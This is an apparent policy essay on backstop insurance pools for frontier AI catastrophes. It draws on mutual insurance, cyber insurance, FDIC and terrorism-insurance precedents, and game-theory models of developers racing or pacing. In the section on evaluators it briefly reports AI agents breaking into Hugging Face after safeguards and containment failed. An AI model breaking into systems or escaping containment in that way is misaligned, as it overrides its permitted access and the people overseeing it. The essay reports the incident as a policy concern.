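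*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) identifies seven ways in which liability insurers influence their customers, including pricing, contract terms, claims management and help preventing losses. It looks for these activities in five areas, among them medical and legal malpractice. Because the article relies on earlier literature, it is better evidence of what insurers do than of how many mistakes insurers prevent.

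A law firm that chooses a mutual may also have been unusually careful to begin with. Lawyers who behave badly can lose their licenses, with or without insurance. Malpractice claims are common enough for a mutual to learn from them, but a pool for AI catastrophes would have too few claims to learn from. AI developers would also have to let inspectors see training methods that their competitors would want to copy.

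According to Trout, scholars broadly agree that mutuals produce less moral hazard and prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers. Members keep the savings from fewer accidents, and they tend to know more about one another than an outside insurer would. Nearly all the best-known examples of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals.

But success stories cannot show how often mutuals succeed. American Nuclear Insurers, which Trout regards as one of the best examples of an insurer that prevents losses, is investor-owned. Its success may have more to do with specialization and the lack of competitors than with ownership. A developers' mutual would share those advantages, but a specialist insurer with outside owners might do nearly as well.

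### The case against regulation by insurance

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers could sometimes encourage safety better than governments because they are better at gathering and using information. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal, they also argued that insurers, unlike government regulators, have a competitive motive to reduce risk.

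Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think this hope is greatly exaggerated. They argue that most of an insurer's tools against moral hazard only limit the harm that insurance would otherwise cause. The $10 billion retention illustrates their point. It raises the developer's stake from $4 billion to $12 billion, but the stake would have been $20 billion without insurance. Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz see a deductible as the absence of insurance. He partly agrees, but thinks even a small deductible can change behavior considerably.

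Cyber insurance is the critics' main example. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recall that the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting in 2012 on how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and reward companies that adopted them, much as fire insurers do with sprinklers.

The market grew, but insurers mostly relied on questionnaires instead of examining their customers' computers. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same.

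Schwarcz and Wolff also explain why the insurers did not improve their checks. Customers and brokers disliked intrusive assessments and could go to a competitor with an easier form. Companies kept most incidents secret, and even insurers' claims records often did not show which safeguards had been in place. Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they had to double or triple many customers' premiums.

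This is a strong case against expecting insurance alone to make AI safer. But it is a history of one industry and doesn't compare similar companies with and without insurance, so it cannot show that security would have been just as good if nobody had bought cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s, which could be true even if many companies set it up badly.

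A compulsory mutual would avoid the competition between insurers that kept their checks light. But the AI developers would own the mutual, and they might all prefer light checks too. Suppose strict inspections halved each member's chance of causing the $20 billion loss. Each would save an average of $100 million a year, counting its own accidents and its share of the others'. If the inspections cost each developer more than that in delayed products, all five would vote for less strict ones.

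Schwarcz and Wolff would put government rules first, including mandatory incident reports, audits and tests. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards work, but regulators can at least force companies to supply the data. Congress did not pass a broad cybersecurity reporting law until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. A pool could require incident reports from its members in the meantime, but not from developers outside it.

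### Trout's reply

Trout accepts much of this criticism but thinks it applies best to frequent, moderate losses. Insurers can learn about those from claims, but an insurer that might owe billions to one customer could go bankrupt before it learned anything. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones. After government intervention brought insurers into the nuclear and terrorism markets, they tried to model the risks in advance.

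He finds some support in studies of pollution. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have little benefit and sometimes makes matters worse. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to reduce the harm. These studies support his theory better than the nuclear history does because they also include cases where insurance failed. The study of American drivers mentioned earlier also found that those who accepted monitoring became 30% safer, so monitoring can change behavior, at least when the insurer can measure it continuously.

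The other part of Trout's answer is specialization. A general insurer might assign AI catastrophes to someone already busy with other risks, but a mutual for frontier developers would have no other business. Even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialized insurers can be quite effective at preventing losses. Trout's proposed ban on captives would also stop the richest developers from avoiding this outside scrutiny.

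Schwarcz and Wolff agree that rough prices can keep cyber insurers solvent, but they object that these prices give a customer little reason to improve its security. Trout points out that cyber insurance has generally been profitable. In 2017, insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of premiums despite the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, and he blames the later ransomware surge largely on the pandemic. Profitability does not answer the objection about security, though, and Trout concedes that the industry's overall results are weak evidence of how accurately it prices individual customers.

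Trout replies that a rough price can still be useful. If a pool charged developers by computing power, they might train fewer large models, even if they took no more care over each one. He thinks competition pushes developers to do too much as well as to be too careless, so training fewer models could reduce the total risk. The charge would also discourage some harmless projects.

Even a specialist insurer can prevent only the dangers it recognizes. Life insurers weathered the coronavirus pandemic fairly well because they had modeled pandemics for years, while many property insurers suffered heavy losses because they had not expected long lockdowns. Trout would therefore require the AI insurer to search systematically for new threats. Reddy adds that reactor designs were fairly stable and physics limited how reactors could fail, whereas frontier AI systems change quickly and fail in poorly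 understood ways.

The comparison with nuclear power is weaker still for deliberate misuse, which insurers already find hard to control. Trout adds that improving one company's security may only send attackers to another. A pool that covered biological or cyber attacks would face many of the same problems as cyber insurers, with far larger possible losses.

### Who should pay the evaluators

Many of the pool's controls depend on honest tests of members' models. Weil objects to a popular plan for government-licensed private organizations to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire such organizations, and Connecticut has approved a pilot scheme with up to five of them. The developers would usually choose and pay their own evaluators, which creates the conflict of interest that Koivula and Tlaie's fund is meant to prevent. Weil compares this to the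 years before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of risky securities shopped around for generous credit ratings.

One proposal would make developers carry liability insurance and let the insurers arrange the evaluations. An insurer that charged a dangerous developer too little would have to pay when something went wrong, and one that charged too much would lose the customer. The insurer could also keep checking the developer during the policy and require it to fix problems before renewing the cover.

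Weil uses Underwriters Laboratories to explain when having manufacturers pay for safety testing works. Fire insurers backed the organization when it began in 1894, but manufacturers now pay for its tests. A faulty product would usually hurt the manufacturer's own customers, so those customers want strict tests. An AI system might instead harm people who have never dealt with its developer or the customer who used it. Car insurers have a direct interest in protecting such outsiders because they pay when their customers injure someone, and the safety institute they fund rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

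This argument is convincing for losses that the insurer can afford. Weil admits that it fails for the most extreme risks, where he says an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. For example, an insurer with $2 billion to lose would expect to lose only $200,000 a year from a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, whether the disaster did $2 billion of damage or $2 trillion. Avoiding that expected loss is unlikely to justify paying for much extra testing.

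Weil expects the two kinds of risk to overlap, because stronger security and better containment help against both. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the weakened safeguards and failed containment behind this incident would also contribute to the worst scenarios.

The developers' pool would have more money at stake than a typical insurer, but its evaluators would ultimately work for the companies they tested. An independent body could choose the evaluators, as in Koivula and Tlaie's proposal. Weil wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, while the government monitors the risks that premiums do not reflect. If the same rules applied to a mutual, outside experts could check whether its members were being too lenient with one another.

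## Making promises hold before and after a disaster

A backstop pool consists mostly of promises. Members promise to pay assessments after a loss and to keep funding safety work in years when nothing goes wrong. The pool promises to enforce its standards against the companies that own it. The state promises to pay losses above a limit, but only up to the amount it agreed to.

Each promise can fail for a different reason. Assessments fall due when AI companies are least able to pay them. After ten years without an accident, safety spending looks unnecessary. Members who sit on the pool's board may excuse one another's breaches. A government may pay far more than it promised if victims are desperate, or dispute whether it owes anything if it is short of money.

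### When a member cannot pay its share

Suppose one of the five invented developers causes its $100 billion catastrophe and the pool has no cap. The developer at fault pays $20 billion and its four peers owe $20 billion each. If one peer is already insolvent, the other three owe $26.7 billion each, but none can pay more than $20 billion. Victims therefore receive $80 billion, and $20 billion goes unpaid.

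A capped pool copes better when a member fails to pay. If four members normally owe $5 billion each and one defaults, the other three can cover its share by paying $6.7 billion each, provided the rules let the pool charge them more than the usual cap. The founders should therefore set ordinary assessments well below what members can afford.

Even a solvent member has a reason to delay payment. At 5% interest, a developer that spends a year disputing a $20 billion assessment in court earns $1 billion by keeping the money. The contract could require members to pay first and dispute the assessment afterward, with interest on any refund.

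If the invented pool tried to save up beforehand instead, it would probably suffer a catastrophe before it had saved enough, even at $4 billion a year. At $1 billion a year, a reserve would take a century to reach $100 billion without investment returns, or about 41 years with a 4% return. Even if shared research cut the yearly risk to a tenth of its original level, the chance of a catastrophe within those 41 years would be 19%. A smaller reserve is still useful, because it can pay victims' urgent costs while the pool collects the rest.

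Collateral is money or securities that a member sets aside for the pool but still owns. It protects the pool if the member goes bankrupt, as long as the contract keeps other creditors from claiming it. If a hypothetical developer earns 10% a year on money in its business and 4% on government bonds, setting aside $5 billion in bonds costs it $300 million a year in lost earnings, compared with $200 million in expected assessments for its peers' catastrophes. In the uncapped pool, a member would have to set aside all $20 billion it has, leaving nothing to run the business.

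The pool could also borrow after a catastrophe and repay the loan with a surcharge on members' revenue. Suppose the state advances $60 billion and the four surviving developers have combined sales of $200 billion a year. A 5% surcharge would repay the advance in six years, ignoring interest, or in 12 years if the catastrophe halved their sales. This arrangement depends on finding a lender and on members continuing to make sales, rather than on money saved in advance.

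Members' promises to pay do not help if a member can resign as soon as trouble appears. A developer that learns of a rival's near miss might leave in March and avoid being charged for a catastrophe in June. To prevent this, the contract could keep a developer liable, for perhaps five years after it leaves, for catastrophes from models that any member released while the developer belonged to the pool. Its parent company should guarantee the debt, so that the developer cannot avoid paying by moving its assets to a sister company.

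| Safeguard | Money available at once | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Whatever the pool has saved | Members give up the money for decades | The catastrophe comes too early, or members vote for refunds |
| Collateral | The full amount set aside | Lower returns on that money | Other creditors win a claim to it |
| Revenue surcharge | None without a lender | Higher prices or lower profits for years | Customers stop buying |
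| Liability after exit | None | Members find it harder to leave or merge | The former member is insolvent |

A pool of five would do better to combine a reserve for the first payments with collateral for capped assessments than to rely on any single safeguard. Every version should also keep members liable after they leave, because this costs little and the other safeguards would otherwise apply only to members that choose to stay.

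### Guaranty funds and the 2009 banking crisis

State laws limit what an insurance guaranty fund, the model for Friedman's proposal, can collect in a year. This protects healthy insurers but can make claimants wait after a large failure. If a similar rule limited yearly assessments to 2% of revenue, the four hypothetical peers with $200 billion of combined sales would pay $4 billion a year and need 20 years to raise $80 billion. Guaranty funds can work within such limits because most insurers are small compared with the whole industry, an advantage that a five-member pool lacks.

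The FDIC collected money in advance, but its decade of charging most banks nothing is a warning against letting contributions lapse in quiet years. According to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the agency's history of the crisis, the fund held $1.33 for every $100 of insured deposits at the end of 1996 and $1.21 ten years later, because deposits had grown faster than the fund. A new law then let the agency charge every bank again, but it also required credits for banks that had helped rebuild the fund in the 1990s, and the ratio had barely changed when the crisis began.

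No bank failed in 2005 or 2006, but 140 failed in 2009. The FDIC raised $5.5 billion that year through a special assessment, hoping to keep its insurance fund's balance above zero, but the balance was minus $20.9 billion by the end of the year. Much of this deficit reflected failures that the agency expected but had not yet paid for. The agency still had cash, though its staff projected a shortage starting in early 2010.

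The FDIC then made banks prepay their regular charges for the next three and a quarter years, collecting $45.7 billion on December 30, 2009. Murton (2009), in *Special Assessment, Restoration Plan and Proposal for Maintaining Fund Liquidity*, explained the reasoning to the agency's board. Another special assessment would have reduced banks' earnings immediately, just after the industry had reported a quarterly loss of $3.7 billion. Banks could record a prepayment as an asset and spread the expense over the following years. If the FDIC had borrowed from the Treasury, it would have paid interest and no longer relied directly on the industry for its cash.

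In an FDIC press release (2009), the agency's chair, Sheila Bair, described the choice as one of "how and when the industry fulfills its obligation to the insurance fund." The plan excused banks that the payment would have endangered, and it promised departing banks a refund of anything they did not owe. The fund did not run out of cash. *Banks Have the FDIC's Back in Times of Need*, an opinion article in American Banker, reports that the agency later returned $5.7 billion it had not needed.

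An AI pool could copy the method but would get much less from it. If the four peers each prepaid three and a quarter years of the invented $800 million annual contribution, the pool would collect $10.4 billion, or 13% of the $80 billion they owe. The pool would also have no regular income for those years, so it could not pay for safety research just after a catastrophe had shown how badly the industry needed it. The FDIC had thousands of banks to charge, many of them with plenty of spare cash, and a bank could not easily give up deposit insurance. The FDIC could also excuse a few weak banks without losing much money, whereas excusing one of the four peers would reduce the AI pool's prepayments by a quarter.

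The FDIC's later reforms may be more useful to a pool than the emergency payment. The agency calculated how its fund would have fared from 1950 to 2010 under different charges. It found that steady, moderate charges would have kept the balance above zero through both of the period's banking crises only if the fund had held more than 2% of insured deposits before each began. It made 2% its long-term target. Congress removed the upper limit on the fund, and the FDIC suspended dividends to banks. Under the new plan, charges fall as the fund grows, but not to zero.

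An AI pool could apply the same idea by separating its reserve from its research budget. Once the reserve was full, members would contribute less for claims but the same amount for research. They could cut research funding only by an open vote, perhaps with the agreement of an outside trustee.

### Recovering the money after a terrorist attack

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the American program's current terms. The government pays nothing unless insured losses in a year exceed $200 million. Each insurer then bears losses up to 20% of its relevant premiums from the year before, and the government pays 80% of the rest. Neither the insurers nor the government owe anything for losses above $100 billion in a year.

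Afterward, the Treasury must recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*, the government takes the smaller of the total insured loss and about $53.3 billion, subtracts the insurers' own share of the losses, and collects 140% of the difference.

Suppose an attack causes $40 billion of insured losses, of which insurers bear $25 billion and the government $15 billion. The Treasury must then collect 140% of $15 billion, or $21 billion, so taxpayers get back more than they paid. If the attack instead causes $100 billion of losses and each side bears half, the 140% applies to only $3.3 billion, so the Treasury must collect just $4.6 billion of the $50 billion it paid. Recovering the rest is discretionary, as industry witness Sartain (2025) told Congress in *The Reauthorization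 of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

The duty to repay is therefore weakest after the largest disasters, when the government has paid the most. This may be sensible, since a huge surcharge could damage an already struggling economy. But an industry that expects a future government to waive the surcharge will treat part of the public money as a gift. The government also has only until 2029 to collect the mandatory surcharge, which would leave about two years after an attack in late 2027.

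The Treasury appears never to have certified an attack under the program, so nobody knows whether a government would impose these charges on companies recovering from a disaster. The insured losses from September 11 would be about $60 billion in 2025 dollars, according to testimony in Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. After an attack of that size, the Treasury could have discretion over whether to recoup much of what it paid out.

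A pool's founders could avoid this weakness by fixing the surcharge in advance, for example at 5% of members' AI revenue until they had repaid the state. Their payments would fall if their revenue fell. Members would still lobby for a waiver, but a government would have to change the law to grant one.

### Why a state cannot refuse to help

Charity hazard occurs when people take less care because they expect to be rescued. A homeowner who expects disaster relief may skip flood insurance, even though nobody has promised to rebuild the house. Charity hazard differs from ordinary moral hazard because the person has no contract and pays no premium.

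*Underwriting the Agent Economy* doubts that a government could refuse to help disaster victims. Trout shares this doubt and extends it to bailouts of critical industries. Before the invented catastrophe, the state would like all five developers to believe it will pay nothing, since they might then take more care and build a larger pool. Once the catastrophe has happened, refusing to pay cannot prevent it. The state would be leaving victims with up to $80 billion of losses only to warn other developers, and most voters would disapprove.

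If the state compensates the victims but lets the developer go bankrupt, the developer still loses its $20 billion, so it has as much reason to be careful as before. Its customers and the public, however, have less reason to demand that it carry insurance. If the state rescues the developer too, the developer has less to lose. A safeguard that halves the hypothetical developer's 1% risk normally saves it $100 million a year in expected losses. If its owners think there is an even chance that the state will rescue them in full, the saving drops to $50 million.

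A promise to help victims but let shareholders lose everything is therefore easier to keep than a promise to help nobody. The law could require any rescued developer to hand its shares to the state. It could also let the state pay victims directly and claim the money back from the pool.

Congress can raise even a legal limit during a crisis. In 2009, it raised the amount the FDIC could borrow from the Treasury from $30 billion to $100 billion, and temporarily to $500 billion. The agency did not use the credit, and banks would have had to repay any borrowing. But an AI developer could reasonably conclude that a $60 billion limit on public help would not hold after a $300 billion catastrophe.

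### Voluntary pledges in 2026

Developers' promises to be careful may not hold if no collateral or law backs them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had written the pledge itself, so it needed nobody's permission to change it.

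On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed a joint commitment at the White House. An opinion article in Common Dreams calls it voluntary and nonbinding, and argues that only a public license with insurance and compensation funds attached would be adequate. The commitment covers internal controls and outside auditors, which would also be useful in a pool. But a company that breaks it owes nothing to the others, and the public cannot sue to enforce it.

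A voluntary public pledge gives employees and journalists something to measure a company against, and the change to Anthropic's policy attracted attention because the earlier version was explicit. These cases show, however, that a developer may abandon a burdensome promise when its rivals have not made the same one. A pool contract would at least require other members to consent to a change.

The same article reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of this. It warns that such contracts discourage a pause. They would also make it harder for the pool to collect after a catastrophe, because a bankrupt member's computing suppliers would compete with the pool for whatever money was left. If the pool relied on a member's general promise to pay, the member might already have promised the same money to someone else.

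### When rivals can hold one another back

In September, several AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down together without a government. Their answer also shows when members of a pool might keep a promise that no court enforces.

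In the game, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the chance of one stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

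Until then, a company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. The companies can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge. Which of these is stable depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it really is:

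- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them, so both companies would be better off if both paced. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races too, so it has no reason to slow down alone. This resembles the reasoning behind Anthropic's revised policy.

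Where both outcomes are stable, the threat of racing can keep both companies pacing. Each company paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each company as mutual racing, provided the hazard is never too high for mutual racing to be a believable threat.

Secrecy weakens the threat. A company can build a better model internally, and by the time it releases the model, its rival may be unable to catch up. With the numbers above, a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas put the value of pacing at 0.40 and of immediate mutual racing at 0.345. Cheating against a rival that never finds out is worth 0.417. Cheating is worth more than pacing once the delay before discovery exceeds about 0.61 of the model's arbitrary units of time. Fudenberg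 and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay. A pool's inspectors could do the same.

Shared safety research also helps by raising g. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in the constant-hazard example, the upper boundary would fall from 1 to 0.8. The hazard of 0.9 would then lie above the boundary, so unconditional racing would stop being stable. But when the hazard grows steadily with the gap, racing remains stable at some levels of risk even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the companies can.

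When the hazard is low, better inspections do not help either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if companies also care enough about near-term profits, every stable outcome that starts with them level at the safety limit is a permanent race. No threat or mutual understanding can change that, so the pool would have to change what the companies stand to lose. They note that pacing is easier to sustain if companies bear some of a disaster's social cost, as assessments would make them do.

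Their model assumes that a disaster at one company ruins the other. In the invented example, a rival's catastrophe costs a developer nothing if there is no pool, so shared assessments of $20 billion would make the assumption more realistic. However, the model includes only two companies, and it assumes that safety knowledge advances regardless of what they spend and that everyone knows how dangerous each step is. Five developers who disagreed about the danger could also disagree about whether anyone had broken the agreement.

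### Punishing only those who promised

Racing forever is a drastic punishment, since it exposes everyone to the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study a milder punishment. They model a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs to race for a large prize and tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

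In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. A developer that wins by skipping them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Suppose skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, the group does better when developers skip precautions, and they do. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any help. Between those levels, the group would do better with safety, but risky behavior spreads.

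Punishing every developer that skips precautions reduces unsafe behavior when risk is moderate, but it can also suppress such behavior when risk is low and the behavior counts as useful innovation in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to make a safety commitment, which takes effect only if both sides agree. A developer that commits and then cheats loses speed as a punishment, but one that openly refuses to commit faces no penalty. In their simulations, this reduced unsafe behavior at moderate risk and left low-risk innovation largely alone.

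Commitment works partly because the most successful committed developers are careful only with partners who have also committed, so a developer that refuses to commit cannot exploit their caution. This is a reason for a pool to reserve some benefits for members, although withholding safety research from outsiders would increase the risk to the public.

How much punishing a cheat slows the punisher also matters. When it slowed both equally, some developers that made commitments and broke them survived in the population. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing at no loss to the other developer. This favors giving the job to the pool's independent staff, since a member that reports a rival may lose a customer or investor they share.

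A deposit could make the penalty automatic. Suppose a member saves $300 million by skipping a safeguard that the pool requires, and inspectors have an even chance of finding out. Buying the safeguard is cheaper on average only if the penalty is more than $600 million. If the member deposited that much on joining, the pool would not have to sue for the money, and an outside arbitrator could decide on the breach without a members' vote.

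Han and colleagues' conclusion that leaving honest risk-takers alone is often best for everyone does not carry over to catastrophes, because in their model a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A developer outside a real pool could cause $100 billion of damage to strangers, and it would not help them that the developer had openly refused to join. Han and colleagues also report results only for pairs of developers, though they expect larger groups to behave similarly.

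### Expiry dates and reviews

Trout recommends that a government program for AI risk expire on a set date or gradually shift responsibility to the companies. Without such a clause, a subsidy meant for a young industry could continue long after developers and insurers were able to cover the costs themselves.

Terrorism insurance shows that regular renewals can have this effect. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that every renewal through 2015 reduced the government's exposure. The losses an insurer must bear before receiving federal money rose from 7% of its premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2020. The GAO also warned that further changes of this kind could make cover more expensive or harder to find.

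The program has proved difficult to end. Congress created it in 2002, and it now runs until December 31, 2027. The House Committee on Financial Services' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) recommended passing a bill to extend it. That bill would add seven years, according to Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, a fact sheet from a property industry group that wants the extension. An industry that has built its contracts around public cover will always have a strong case that withdrawing it would be disruptive. That case is weaker against a law that changes the terms automatically than against one that forces a choice between full renewal and none.

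For example, the invented pool could begin with its $5 billion cap per peer and raise it by $1 billion a year. After three years, the cap would exceed $7.5 billion, the level above which members start to fund research voluntarily, and the state's share of a $100 billion catastrophe would have fallen from $60 billion to $48 billion. After 15 years, the developers would bear the whole loss. A review could slow the increase if members' finances had weakened, but the contract should require an independent reviewer and published reasons for any slowdown.

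The pool's expiry must not cancel obligations for models already released. If the pool closed in 2040 and a model released in 2039 later caused a catastrophe, former members should still owe their assessments, and the state should still owe its layer. Otherwise, both would have a reason to let the pool lapse once a dangerous model was in use.
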